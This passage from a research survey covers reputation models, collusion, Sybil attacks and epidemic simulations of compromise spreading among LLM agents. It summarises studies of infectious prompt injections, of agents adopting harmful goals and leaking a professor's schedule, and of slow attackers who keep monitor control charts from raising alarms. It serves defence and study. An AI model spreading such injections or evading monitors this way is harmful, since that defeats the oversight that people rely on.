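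A seller who makes nine small honest sales and then cheats on a large one has a score of 10/11, or 0.91, before the fraud and 10/12, or 0.83, after it, which still looks reliable. The formula counts sales but ignores their size. It also assumes that a seller's actions are independent, with the same odds of honesty each time. A strategic seller violates this assumption by acting honestly at first in order to cheat later.

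Jøsang and Ismail mention a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

Two of the paper's extensions help somewhat. One weights each rating by the value of the sale. If the small sales were worth 10 euros each and the large one 1,000, and the weight is the value divided by 1,000, the nine honest sales add up to r = 0.09. A buyer considering the large sale then sees a score of 0.52, barely above a newcomer's. This score reflects the evidence fairly, but the weighting also holds back honest sellers who have only had small orders.

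The other extension multiplies all old ratings by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 whenever a new rating arrives. With a factor of ½ and equal weights, the seller's score drops from 0.75 to 0.50 after the fraud, a much clearer warning than before. But forgetting also lets the score recover quickly, and three more small honest sales bring it back to 0.72.

### Trust that passes from agent to agent

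In a large society, most pairs of agents have never dealt with each other. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed for file-sharing networks, fills the gap by assuming that agents who deal honestly also rate honestly. It gives every member a global score by repeating the update

t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

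until the scores stop changing. The symbols have the following meanings:

- t is the list of scores, which add up to 1.
- C is a table of local trust. Its entry cᵢⱼ is agent i's good dealings with agent j minus the bad ones, with negative results set to zero, divided by the total of these figures over everyone i has rated. Each agent thus has one unit of trust to hand out.
- Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, so that agent j's new score is the sum of cᵢⱼtᵢ over all raters i. Praise from a high scorer counts for more.
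- p spreads one unit of trust over a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders.
- a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of every score comes directly from p.

In a society of three honest agents, A, B and C, only A is pre-trusted. A trusts B and C equally, B trusts only A, and C trusts A and B equally. If a is 0.2 and A starts with all the trust, the initial scores are (1, 0, 0). The first update gives (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the second gives (0.68, 0.24, 0.08), and the scores converge to (0.51, 0.29, 0.20).

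Two colluders, M and N, now join and give all their trust to each other. After M makes one honest delivery to C, C divides its trust equally among A, B and M.

| Agent | Without the pair, a = 0.2 | With the pair, a = 0 | With the pair, a = 0.2 | With the pair, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (pre-trusted) | 0.51 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.29 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
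| M and N together | – | 1 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

If a is zero, the pre-trusted member has no special role and the pair ends up with all the trust, because a little flows from C to M in every round and none comes back. With a = 0.2, a fifth of all trust returns to A in each round, wherever it was. If an amount x enters the pair per round, the pair holds x + 0.8x + 0.64x + ..., which adds up to x/0.2, or 5x. In general, a closed group can multiply the trust it receives from outside by 1/a. A larger a weakens the colluders, but it also makes the scores depend more on who is pre-trusted and less on anyone's conduct.

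Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks of about a hundred members. When 40 percent of the members formed a ring of this kind and supplied only fake files, about 87 percent of downloads were fake if members chose sources at random, and about 10 percent if they used the scores. Much of that 10 percent came from honest members, who passed on fake files by mistake 5 percent of the time. The result depends on the pre-trusted members being honest, as they were in every simulation. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a pre-trusted member in the ring would compromise the scores.

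Under EigenTrust, colluders did better when they behaved well some of the time. They did the most damage when they sent genuine files in half of their dealings, which made 28 percent of all downloads fake. Dividing the roles took fewer genuine uploads. Some malicious members acted as spies, who supplied only genuine files and gave all the trust they earned to partners who supplied only fakes. This produced about 5,000 fake downloads for some 400 genuine uploads, whereas mixed behaviour needed more than 1,000 genuine uploads to produce as many fakes. A spy's score keeps rising because nobody has reason to complain about the files it sends. The paper acknowledges that EigenTrust also offers no protection against a member who sends a virus once in a hundred dealings.

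### Why raters lie

Both models depend on honest ratings. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (Yu and Singh, 2002) cites findings that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were closely correlated, which suggests that people returned praise and retaliated against complaints. A seller can suppress bad ratings by threatening to retaliate, and a competitor can submit fake bad ratings.

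Jøsang and Ismail give less weight to ratings from members with poor or short records. This limits the effect of false ratings from newcomers, but not from malicious members who have built good records. Another approach pays raters to be honest. Because the system cannot verify what happened in a past deal, it pays each rater according to how well their rating predicts another rater's report.

An example of Loiseau's shows why this can work. Half of all sellers are good and satisfy 85 percent of buyers, and the rest satisfy 45 percent. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the seller is probably poor and that the next buyer is more likely than usual to be dissatisfied too. The system scores each rating by the logarithm of the probability that it implied for what the other rater then reported. If everyone else is honest, the dissatisfied buyer expects −0.69 from reporting the bad deal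 and −0.76 from hiding it, so honesty pays better. (Adding a constant turns these scores into positive payments.)

But if all raters agree to praise every seller, their reports always match and each gets −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when all are honest. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* reports that under every payment scheme of this kind with two possible ratings, raters can earn more by coordinating their lies in some way than by all telling the truth. The paper also presents schemes that resist certain coalitions, depending on how many raters collude and whether they can share their winnings. Agents that can message each other privately would find it easier to reach such an agreement than eBay's customers did.

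### The cost of cheap names

A member with a bad record can also leave and return under a new name. Under the beta formula, this benefits the member as soon as their score falls below ½, the score a newcomer starts with. The obvious response is to distrust newcomers, and Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that no other response does much better.

Members of the population play the cheating game described above with random partners. In every round, a share α of the population leaves and is replaced by newcomers. Everyone can look up the full record of any name, but members can freely take new names. If names were permanent, members could refuse to cooperate with anyone who had cheated in the previous round, and nearly all deals would be honest. When names can be changed, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so to deter cheating, newcomers must be treated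 badly enough to outweigh the gain from it. Genuine newcomers suffer too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

The cheapest way to create this handicap is to let established members cheat newcomers from time to time. Each such deal costs the pair only 1 in total but leaves the established member 3 ahead of the newcomer. Friedman and Resnick show that in a large population with a small rate of mistakes or malice, the best achievable average payoff is

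1 − α/(2 − α),

where full honesty would give 1. If a tenth of the members leave in each round, the society loses about 5 percent of the possible gains, and if a quarter leave, about 14 percent. (The proof covers values of α below 0.3.) Punishing the whole society after every fraud could in theory deter cheats without singling out newcomers. But in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so the punishment would never end. Societies whose agents exist for only one task have a high α and would pay most.

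Entry fees can replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich attacker may keep out honest members who are poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and signs the new identifier without seeing it, much as someone can sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The member stays anonymous but cannot abandon a record and return on equal terms. The scheme still relies on an authority that can recognise when the same person applies twice.

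### One attacker with many identities

Without a central authority to verify identities, an attacker can mount a Sybil attack, in which it uses many names at once to vote, submit ratings and vouch for one another. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that members of a large network cannot prevent this by themselves under realistic conditions.

To learn whether two strangers are distinct, a member can ask a trusted authority, test the strangers itself or rely on the word of others. A test has to demand something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time that the weakest honest member needs for one. An attacker with ρ times the resources of that weakest member can pass as ρ members. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of members, because it can reuse the same computer for each name.

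Attackers can also exploit a rule that accepts any stranger for whom q accepted members vouch. An attacker who controls q accepted identities can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of new ones. Even an attacker with the resources of a single member can gain many identities if honest members test strangers at different times. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, for example, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100. Preventing these attacks would require members to have nearly equal resources and to test everyone simultaneously, and q would have to exceed the number of malicious members. An open agent society is unlikely to meet even the requirement of nearly equal resources, since one participant may run on a phone and another in a data centre.

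Douceur's result implies that only certification by a trusted authority can fully prevent Sybil attacks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate, and that in practice somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making newcomers solve a puzzle that computers can't solve. This wouldn't work in a society of AI agents, because a puzzle that kept out malicious agents would also keep out honest ones, and today's models can solve such puzzles anyway.

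Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric scoring rule can make false identities useless. A rule is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on the members' names. Suppose an attacker copies the whole society, creating a false identity for every member and reproducing the original ratings among the copies. The two halves then differ only in their names, so a symmetric rule must give each copy the same score as its original. The attacker therefore controls an identity that ties with the most trusted member. According to Loiseau, no symmetric rule keeps its rankings safe even when the attacker can add only one false identity.

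A rule can escape this theorem by treating some members as special. EigenTrust does so with its pre-trusted members, although that alone doesn't make it immune. Other rules measure trust from the point of view of a particular member. The maximum-flow rule scores each member by the largest flow of trust that can reach it through the network from the member doing the judging. All trust that reaches an attacker's false identities has to pass through the ratings that others gave the attacker, so if those ratings allow a flow of 0.3, no false identity can score above 0.3. But a thousand false identities could each score 0.3, which may be enough to win a vote. Loiseau adds that false identities can still improve an attacker's rank under this rule, and that another rule, PathRank, also prevents this.

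Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) describe the design problem as a trade-off between three aims, which are scoring any kind of contribution, needing no central authority and resisting Sybil attacks. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. The limit grows more slowly than the number of dealings per user and doesn't depend on the size of the community. Since it applies per user, an attacker who can create identities freely could do that much damage with each one. The protocol is therefore most useful where something else already limits identities.

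### A shared testbed for trust models

Proofs describe the worst case, but a designer choosing between two trust models also wants to know which works better in ordinary conditions. In the early 2000s, researchers usually tested their models in their own simulations, so nobody could compare the results. In 2005, Karen Fullam and colleagues published a specification for a common test, the Agent Reputation and Trust testbed, and research groups entered agents in competitions that used it over the following years.

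The agents played art appraisers. Each knew some periods of painting well and others badly, and clients paid a fixed fee for each valuation. An appraiser could buy opinions from its rivals, who were free to lie, and could also buy reports on how reliable other rivals were. It then assigned a weight to each opinion, and the simulator computed the weighted average as the final valuation. After each round the appraisers learned the paintings' true values, and the more accurate appraisers received more clients. The agent with the most money at the end won.

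In the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed competitions, agents appraised paintings and bought opinions from one another. The paintings, the fees, the message format and the way expertise determined errors were the same for everyone, but entrants supplied the agents. People disputed the rankings mainly for this reason, since an agent's earnings depended on its trust model, how much it spent on opinions and how it answered its rivals. An agent that judged its rivals perfectly but overpaid for opinions could lose to one that judged them badly but spent less. The ranking also depended on who else entered, because a model that detects liars gives an agent no advantage if none of its rivals lie.

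The scenario also made it easier to decide whom to trust than it is in an open population. A small, fixed group of appraisers met repeatedly and learned the truth after every round, so an agent could do well by relying on its own experience and hardly needed reputations. Agents couldn't return under new names or create fake identities. Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen later built a rival testbed, TREET, around a marketplace to allow a wider range of experiments and attacks. A fairer comparison of trust models would put each one into otherwise identical agents and report how accurately it predicts conduct, separately from how much the agents earn.

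### Identity and institutions for LLM agents

Recent proposals for LLM agents mostly start by establishing agents' identities. ERC-8004, proposed in 2025 as a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines public registries for agents, feedback about them and checks on their work. It leaves others to calculate reputation scores, and the proposal acknowledges that Sybil attacks can inflate reputations.

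Chugh and colleagues, whose meeting-scheduling experiments showed how easily one bad agent can stall a group, propose a more complete arrangement called a social harness. It is a layer of software around each agent that governs its dealings with outsiders. The harness signs every message so that the receiver can verify which agent sent it and which known person or organisation that agent represents. It also delivers group messages reliably and in order. A personal firewall checks incoming messages against the owner's policies, the sender's authority and the agent's own experience of the sender. Agents that work together on important tasks agree on a contract, which might specify how many participants a meeting needs and who may postpone it. Each agent also keeps a signed record that nobody can alter unnoticed, which shared institutions can use to investigate misconduct and revoke an offender's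 access.

Unlike EigenTrust, this approach has no global score. Each agent relies on its own experience, so a ring of colluders gains little by praising itself. But private experience is a weak deterrent in a large population, as the threshold of 0.99 showed, so the institutions have to supply public punishment. They also need somebody to certify owners, since signatures alone don't rule out false identities. Chugh and colleagues leave the question of who governs the institutions to later work and have not tested the harness.

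One of their experiments shows an attack that a model of trust and reputation would have to handle. An adversary had several students' agents each ask a professor's agent about its availability on a different weekday, then combined the answers to reconstruct the professor's schedule for the week. In every run, the professor's agent disclosed its availability and named the events on its calendar. All the requests came from real students and looked reasonable, so checking identities or reputations would not have given the agent a reason to refuse. Only someone who could compare the conversations would have noticed the pattern.

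In another experiment, the models refused when their owners asked them outright to lie, but they passed on false information that their owners had given them as fact. An agent would then get a bad rating for a falsehood it spread unknowingly, and someone would still have to trace whether the agent or its owner was responsible. A single score per agent also can't express that authority varies with the subject. For example, a course instructor's agent has the authority to announce a new deadline and a student's agent does not, however honest both have been.

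In the stubborn-agent experiments, which tested reputation among LLM agents, the attacker did best with the old strategy of earning a high trust score before starting to lie. Researchers have also begun to build simulated markets of LLM agents, where buyers and sellers can meet repeatedly.

### When the agent behind the name changes

All these models assume that the agent that earned the record is the agent one is about to deal with. Human traders, even fraudulent ones, keep much the same abilities and habits from week to week. But an LLM agent can keep its name, signing key and good ratings while its owner replaces the model or rewrites its instructions overnight. Someone may also buy the agent together with its reputation, or an attacker may use a hostile message to take it over without its owner noticing.

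Suppose there is a 5 percent chance between any two dealings that something replaces the agent's model or instructions, and that the new version should start with a newcomer's score of ½. Even a perfect record, however long, then supports a trust score of at most 0.95 + 0.05 × ½, or 0.975, and on average only the last twenty or so dealings involved the current version. That would be tolerable if changes happened at random, but an owner who plans a fraud will change the instructions just before the sale that matters, so a change is most likely when the buyer most needs the record.

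A society could attach the score to the agent's exact configuration (its model, instructions and tools) and reset it whenever one of them changes. Honest agents that update often would then have to accept the poor treatment given to newcomers after each update, as in Friedman and Resnick's model with a high α. The configuration also excludes the text the agent reads, so the score would not reflect a prompt injection, and outsiders often can't verify which model a provider is running. Attaching the score to the owner gives a longer record and someone to hold liable, but it doesn't predict what a compromised agent will do. A score for the underlying model could pool evidence from millions of dealings, but it wouldn't distinguish an honest seller from a fraudulent one using the same model.

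Experiments could at least measure how quickly an agent's record loses predictive value under ordinary changes. Researchers would first let agents build up records. They would then change one thing at a time, such as the model version, the instructions, the memory or the owner's goal, and compare each agent's later conduct with what its score predicted. The results could be used to set a forgetting factor, the rate at which a reputation model discounts old evidence, for each kind of change. They would not establish how far to trust an agent whose owner chooses when to make a change and keeps it secret.

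## Rule-based simulations of spreading compromise and strategic attack

The number of malicious members in a society can change from round to round as compromised agents take over others and defenders clean some of them up. Researchers study such processes with agent-based models, simulations in which many members follow stated rules and the researcher observes the collective result. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out one of the earliest, published in 1971, by moving coins on graph paper.

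### How to build and check a simulation

To simulate a spreading attack, a researcher marks each agent as honest or compromised and decides which agents can message each other. In each round, every agent contacts a neighbour. A compromised agent takes over an honest neighbour with one probability and recovers with another, for example because its owner notices the problem. The researcher starts with one compromised agent, runs the simulation for a few hundred rounds and records the outcome.

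Researchers repeat the simulation with different random numbers because chance has a large influence early on. If the first compromised agent recovers before compromising another, the outbreak is over. If 80 out of 100 outbreaks take hold, the standard error of the estimated probability is 4 percentage points, and 10,000 runs would cut it to 0.4. More runs reduce this random error but not any error caused by a wrong rule.

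Researchers usually first test a simulation on cases with a known answer. If agents never recover, for example, the attack should eventually reach everyone connected to the first victim. They then vary each uncertain parameter to see whether the conclusion still holds. Another useful check is to replace the agents' decisions with random ones. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) does this for EconAgent, a simulated economy whose households are LLM agents. EconAgent reproduces a well-known link between output and unemployment, with a correlation of −0.92. When households decided at random whether to work, the correlation was −0.998, because output in this economy depends almost entirely on how many people work. The match with real economies is therefore not evidence about the agents' behaviour.

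The main advantage of rules is that each decision takes only a little arithmetic. By contrast, a single run with a thousand LLM agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours, according to Itkin. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated up to 100,000 rule-based agents, each of which asked five questions per round for 2,000 rounds. The largest runs therefore produced a billion answers each, and the paper used 60 runs for each setting.

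### The epidemic equation

If the population is large and agents meet at random, one equation approximates the average run. Let c be the compromised share of the population. Each compromised agent tries to take over β others per round, of whom a share 1 − c are still honest. Compromised agents recover at a rate of γ per round, after which the attack can succeed on them again. Then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c) − γc.

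Epidemiologists call this the SIS model, for susceptible, infected, susceptible. When c is close to zero, 1 − c is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dc/dt ≈ (β − γ)c. The compromised share therefore grows exponentially if β > γ and shrinks if β < γ. Growth stops when β(1 − c) = γ, which gives a final level of 1 − γ/β. The ratio β/γ is the reproduction number R, the average number of agents that one compromised agent takes over before it recovers, when all the others are honest.

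Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, so that R is 5 and the final level is 80 percent. If the attack starts with one agent in a million, the solution is

c(t) = 0.8 / (1 + 799,999 e^(−0.4t)).

The compromised share reaches 40 percent, half its final level, when 799,999 e^(−0.4t) = 1, which happens after about 34 rounds. It passes 1 percent only in round 23, so a defender who notices the attack then has 11 rounds before the share reaches 40 percent. A population ten times as large would delay the halfway point by only about six rounds. A filter that blocks half of all attempts would delay it to round 89, but 60 percent of agents would still end up compromised.

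The equation leaves out chance, so it can mislead when an outbreak starts with a single agent. In a random simulation with the same rates, the outbreak dies out early with probability γ/β, or one time in five.

### Infectious attacks on language models

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) tested whether an attack could spread this way among real models. Each agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small 2023 model that reads images and text, and kept an album of recent images. In every round, the agents paired off at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image. The attack used an image altered so that agents that had it tended to pick it and to produce a harmful sentence. An agent recovered when newer images pushed the altered one out of its album.

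Only agents asking questions could pass the image on, and only half of the agents asked questions in any round. Gu and colleagues' equation therefore uses βc(1 − c)/2 instead of βc(1 − c), where β is the chance of infection per conversation. This makes the threshold for spread β > 2γ.

In a population of 256, the infectious image started with one agent and reached nearly all of them within 24 rounds. An attacker who took over one agent per round would have reached an eighth of them after 32 rounds. Cutting each album from ten images to two sped up recovery and, in one setting, lowered the share of agents producing the harmful sentence in round 16 from 78 to 54 percent. In a population of a million, almost all agents had produced the sentence before round 32, but the researchers started this run with the image in 1,024 albums to save computation. By their equation, starting with one agent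 would have added at least 14 rounds.

The experiment showed that exponential spread was possible, but it used weak models and an image tuned to them. More recent studies use text and stronger models. In *AgentWorm* (2026), attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, succeeded 40 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the language model. The paper then used the SIS model to project the spread among 40,000 assistants. Each assistant contacts five others per cycle, and each compromised assistant has a 5 percent chance per cycle of being cleaned up. Even with the most resistant language model, about 95 percent of the assistants would end up compromised. To prevent this, owners would have to clean up each compromised assistant within about half a cycle on average. The projection assumes that contacts are random and that the attack's success rate stays the same each time it is passed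 on.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) offers a way to test the second assumption without simulating a whole epidemic. An infected agent meets uninfected agents in many parallel episodes, then the agents it infected do the same, and so on. The share infected in each generation estimates the infection probability p at that step. Spread is roughly exponential if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, or more than five if p is 0.2.

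How often agents encounter infected content can affect an attack's spread more than how easily they are infected. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied assistants that never message each other and only read files that their owners exchange. In twelve runs with 30 assistants each, the attack reached 60 to 80 percent of them with the model GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 percent with two other models. Each assistant infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. The total still grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two steps, because only 18 to 55 percent of the files that assistants read were infected. When they read an infected file, they adopted its goal 69 to 100 percent of the time.

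The SIS equation also treats all agents alike, but 53 percent of the infected assistants infected nobody, and the most infectious 20 percent caused 69 percent of transmissions. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 steps. Cleaning an assistant's memory doesn't end such an outbreak, because the assistant may read the file again. A realistic simulation would have to treat files as carriers with their own removal rate.

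β and γ may not be constant either. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) fitted the equation to the spread of alarm among LLM agents in a simulated evacuation. The alarmed share rose from 5 to 47 percent within 20 seconds, then settled at around 22 percent once the crowd reached safety. The SIS model fitted better than a model in which recovered agents become immune, but no single pair of β and γ could reproduce both the peak and the plateau. The rates in a compromised society may likewise change, for example when owners learn of the attack.

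Researchers can measure parts of β separately. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents another agent's half-finished harmful work and told them to continue. Depending on the model, the agents carried out the harmful action in 40 to 95 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 percent on normal tasks. This measures whether agents adopt harmful behaviour but not whether they pass it on, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a cascade. They also found that two containers (the environments in which agents run) that were supposed to be isolated could exchange data over a default network. A simulation based on the intended connections between agents would have left out that link.

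### How many contacts are safe

Extra links let agents compare answers, which makes honest societies more accurate, but they also give false claims more routes. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when a society can have enough links for accuracy without letting a false claim take off. If every agent has k neighbours, each link exposes a neighbour to the claim τ times on average before the sender is corrected, and an exposed agent adopts it with probability q, then

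R = qτk.

In their example, 32 agents are each right 65 percent of the time and take a majority vote with their neighbours. They need 16 neighbours each to be right 90 percent of the time. With τ = 0.12, this leaves the following room:

| Chance q of adopting the claim | R stays below 1 if k is below | Numbers of neighbours that meet both aims |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31 (all other agents) |
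| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | None |

The calculation assumes independent errors, so agents that share a model would need more neighbours to reach the same accuracy, if they could reach it at all.

In 21,000 simulations, Niu and colleagues found that the threshold is not sharp in a society this small. With q = 1/3 and 16 neighbours, R was only 0.64, but at least seven agents still adopted the claim in 4.6 percent of runs. With 30 neighbours, R was 1.2 and the figure was 19.6 percent. The effect of density also depends on how agents communicate. If each sender divides a fixed amount of attention among its neighbours, extra links weaken the existing ones and R doesn't change.

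A small experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3 fits the formula. A third of the sender's neighbours adopted a false claim whether the sender had two, four or five neighbours, so the average number of direct converts rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.67 with five. When the discussions continued, though, 20 percent of the other agents adopted the claim with two neighbours and 33 percent with either four or five.

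### Slow attackers and control charts

Helm and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a monitor would detect a spreading attack. They adapted the control chart, a factory quality-control tool that tracks one number over time and raises an alarm when it moves more than k standard deviations from its past average. To summarise the whole society in one number, the monitor sends all agents the same questions at regular intervals, measures how much their answers differ between rounds, and condenses the differences into a single coordinate.

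The first experiments used 50 questions and five agents running on GPT-4o mini. Each agent began with answers to a fifth of the questions and had to learn the rest from the others. The correct answers to ten questions changed over time. A chart with a baseline from an early period kept raising false alarms because the agents were still learning. A chart that recalculated its baseline from the previous 200 rounds avoided most of them.

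The researchers then had one agent turn malicious in round 400 and replace a growing share of its answers, up to 75 percent, with a fixed false phrase. When the share reached 75 percent within 10 rounds, the chart raised several alarms in a row. When the increase took 800 rounds, the baseline drifted along with the attack and the number mostly stayed within the chart's limits. The honest agents' accuracy fell more slowly than in the fast attack but ended lower.

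To estimate how often a chart would catch such attacks, they needed hundreds of runs, which would have been too expensive with a language model. They replaced the model with a rule:

1. The agent looks up the three most relevant entries in its memory.
2. If one of them gives the false phrase as the answer to the question, the agent repeats it with probability 0.8.
3. Otherwise, it gives the most relevant stored answer to that question, or "I don't know" if it finds none.

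The 0.8 comes from the earlier experiments, in which honest agents passed on the phrase about 80 percent of the time. Under the rule, agents probably pass it on slightly more often, because the most relevant answer in step 3 may be the false phrase again.

Helm and colleagues ran 100 simulations with no attacker, 100 with a fast attacker that took 100 rounds to reach full strength, and 100 with a slow attacker that took 800 rounds. The fast attack caused a sharp rise in alarms at limits of 2, 3 and 5 standard deviations. The slow attack caused fewer alarms at every limit, and at 5 standard deviations the results were almost the same as with no attacker. That similarity may not hold at 2 and 3 standard deviations, which are more sensitive limits.

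A moving baseline has this weakness because it eventually treats any lasting change as normal. After 200 rounds at a new level, the chart compares the society only with its recent, already corrupted behavior. An attacker who needs to give 100 false answers can give ten in each of ten such periods, or one in each of a hundred. Helm and colleagues prove that, with enough malicious agents and enough time, an attacker can shift the society by a given amount, up to some ceiling, while keeping the alarm rate arbitrarily close to normal. The proof assumes that the tracked number varies independently around a constant average when nobody attacks, which they admit is untrue even in their simulation. They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every slow attacker.

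Confidence in the 100 replications depends on how well the rule imitates the model. Helm and colleagues compare the two in a set of graphs and describe the agents' behaviour as qualitatively similar and their accuracy as nearly identical. They give no numerical measure of the difference, and the graphs don't compare how often the chart raises an alarm, which the replications were meant to measure. They also cite *Gaussian mixture models as a proxy for interacting language models* (2025) as evidence that such substitutes are faithful, but in that paper Wang and Sharifi Kiasari claim only that their statistical model mimics "certain aspects" of interacting language models.

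The same rule let the researchers simulate far larger societies. With 100,000 agents, an average of 999 contacts each and 500 questions, 100 slow attackers got the false phrase into the memories of 57 percent of honest agents. The chart raised alarms only 0.65 times as often as in matching runs without attackers. With ten attackers, the phrase reached 8 percent of honest agents, or 1 percent if agents had nine contacts on average. The outcome depended on the network and on the attackers' share of the population rather than their number, since ten times as many attackers in a society ten times as large had almost the same effect.

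With only 50 questions, one attacker reached every honest agent in societies of every size tested, although in those of 1,000 or more agents this raised the number of alarms by 40 to 80 percent. An agent counts as reached if the phrase is anywhere in its memory, even if the agent never repeats it, so these figures may overstate the harm. They also extrapolate from a number measured among five agents to a society of 100,000.

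### When the attacker responds to the defence

The slow attacker follows a fixed schedule, but a real attacker might study the defence first. In security games, the defender commits to a plan, and the attacker observes it before choosing the most profitable target.

Suppose an inspector can check one of two agents each day. A successful attack on the payments agent costs the society 3 and one on the scheduling agent costs 1, and the attacker gains whatever the society loses. An attack on the agent under inspection fails. If the inspector checks the payments agent with probability x, attacking it yields 3(1 − x) on average, and attacking the scheduling agent yields x. The attacker picks the larger of the two, so the defender should make them equal:

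3(1 − x) = x, which gives x = ¾.

The society then loses 0.75 on average, whichever agent the attacker chooses. Always checking the payments agent would raise the loss to 1, because the attacker would strike the other agent, and splitting the time equally would raise it to 1.5. The plan works even if the attacker knows the probabilities, but each day's choice has to remain secret, because an attacker who knew it would always strike the unchecked agent and gain 1.5 on average. In 2007, police at Los Angeles airport began to schedule checkpoints with software that solves larger games of this kind.

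### Filling in the payoffs by simulation

The inspector's problem is easy because the payoffs are known. In a market with dozens of trading agents, each agent's profit depends on thousands of orders, so nobody can work out the payoffs by hand. Researchers instead estimate them by simulation, a method called empirical game-theoretic analysis. They choose a few strategies for each type of agent, simulate combinations of these strategies many times, and record the average profits in a table. They then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no agent would profit from switching to another strategy in the table.

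If 25 similar traders can each choose among ten strategies, the table must cover about 52 million combinations. A common shortcut is to consider one trader at a time and treat the other 24 as three blocks of eight, with each block sharing a strategy. This leaves 2,200 combinations to simulate.

In 2017, Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman used this method to study spoofing, in which a trader places large orders to mislead others about demand. In their simulated market, the spoofer placed buy orders just below the best genuine bid, where they were unlikely to go through. Some traders ignored the public list of open orders, while others used it to predict which prices would be accepted. Using the list was profitable without a spoofer, but it also made the market vulnerable to spoofing, because fake orders raised these traders' estimates and pushed up the price.

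Wang and Wellman then recalculated the equilibrium to let traders adapt to the spoofer. Fewer of them used the list, and the total gains from trade generally fell. But in most versions of the market, some traders kept using it, so spoofing still worked. In 2021, they and two colleagues used the model to test defences, including hiding the orders closest to the current price.

Reviews in an agent society could create a similar problem. Suppose a buyer's agent gains 10 by relying on honest reviews, 4 by relying on fake ones and 6 by ignoring reviews. A seller's agent that fakes its reviews gains 5u − 2, where u is the share of buyers who rely on reviews. In equilibrium, two thirds of sellers fake their reviews and 40 percent of buyers rely on reviews. Buyers gain 6 on average, the same as if reviews didn't exist.

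Manipulation can also harm people outside the simulated market. In 2023, Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Wellman studied a trader who held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from the market's transactions. They tested both simple manipulation strategies and ones the manipulator learned by trial and error. The manipulator did worse in the market but more than made up for it on the contract. Total gains from trade in the market fell, and anyone holding the opposite side of the contract lost money without having traded there. A measure of utility that covered only the market's members would have left out this loss.

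An equilibrium of this kind accounts only for the strategies in the table, and an attacker may think of another. Researchers can reduce this problem by training a new strategy against the current equilibrium, adding it to the table if it does better than the equilibrium strategy, and repeating until they find no further improvement.

### When a rule can stand in for a language model

Both kinds of simulation depend on rules that behave enough like the agents they replace. Itkin argues that whether this is possible depends mainly on what each agent sees. If all agents respond to the same number, such as a market-wide price, individual deviations average out and the simulation's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the population N grows. If agents respond to information shared only within their own community, part of the error remains however large the communities become. If they respond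 to their neighbours, the error depends on the network. Rules for agents with long memories must also keep track of the past.

A simple rule can also fail by treating every agent as average when agents respond nonlinearly to their contacts. Suppose an agent repeats a claim with probability s², where s is the share of its contacts who already repeat it. If s is 0 for half the agents and 0.8 for the other half, the average probability of repeating the claim is 32 percent. A rule that gives every agent the average s, 0.4, predicts only 16 percent.

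Itkin recorded five predictions of the theory in advance, then tested them by fitting simple rules to the decisions of a DeepSeek model in EconAgent. All five held for decisions about spending. Two failed for decisions about whether to work, because an error that should have shrunk as the population grew from 100 to 3,200 stayed at 0.018. Itkin later traced this to the averaging problem, which accounts for an error of exactly that size. When the test was repeated on 13 sets of decisions from five companies' models, the three central predictions held for 12 of the sets. This is good evidence for the theory in ordinary societies, but none of the tests included an attacker.

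An attacker can choose the wording of a message, which most rules ignore. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle and let each move forwards, stay or move back after reading where the others were. When the text summarised the positions in six numbers, agents running on a GPT model gathered in all 12 runs in which their moves drew them towards alignment. When it listed the positions as a histogram, they gathered in none. With a Claude model and the larger of two step sizes, the results reversed. In a separate test, adding irrelevant text to the same six numbers changed the GPT model's choices more than switching between descriptions did. A rule that takes only the positions as input can't reproduce any of these effects.

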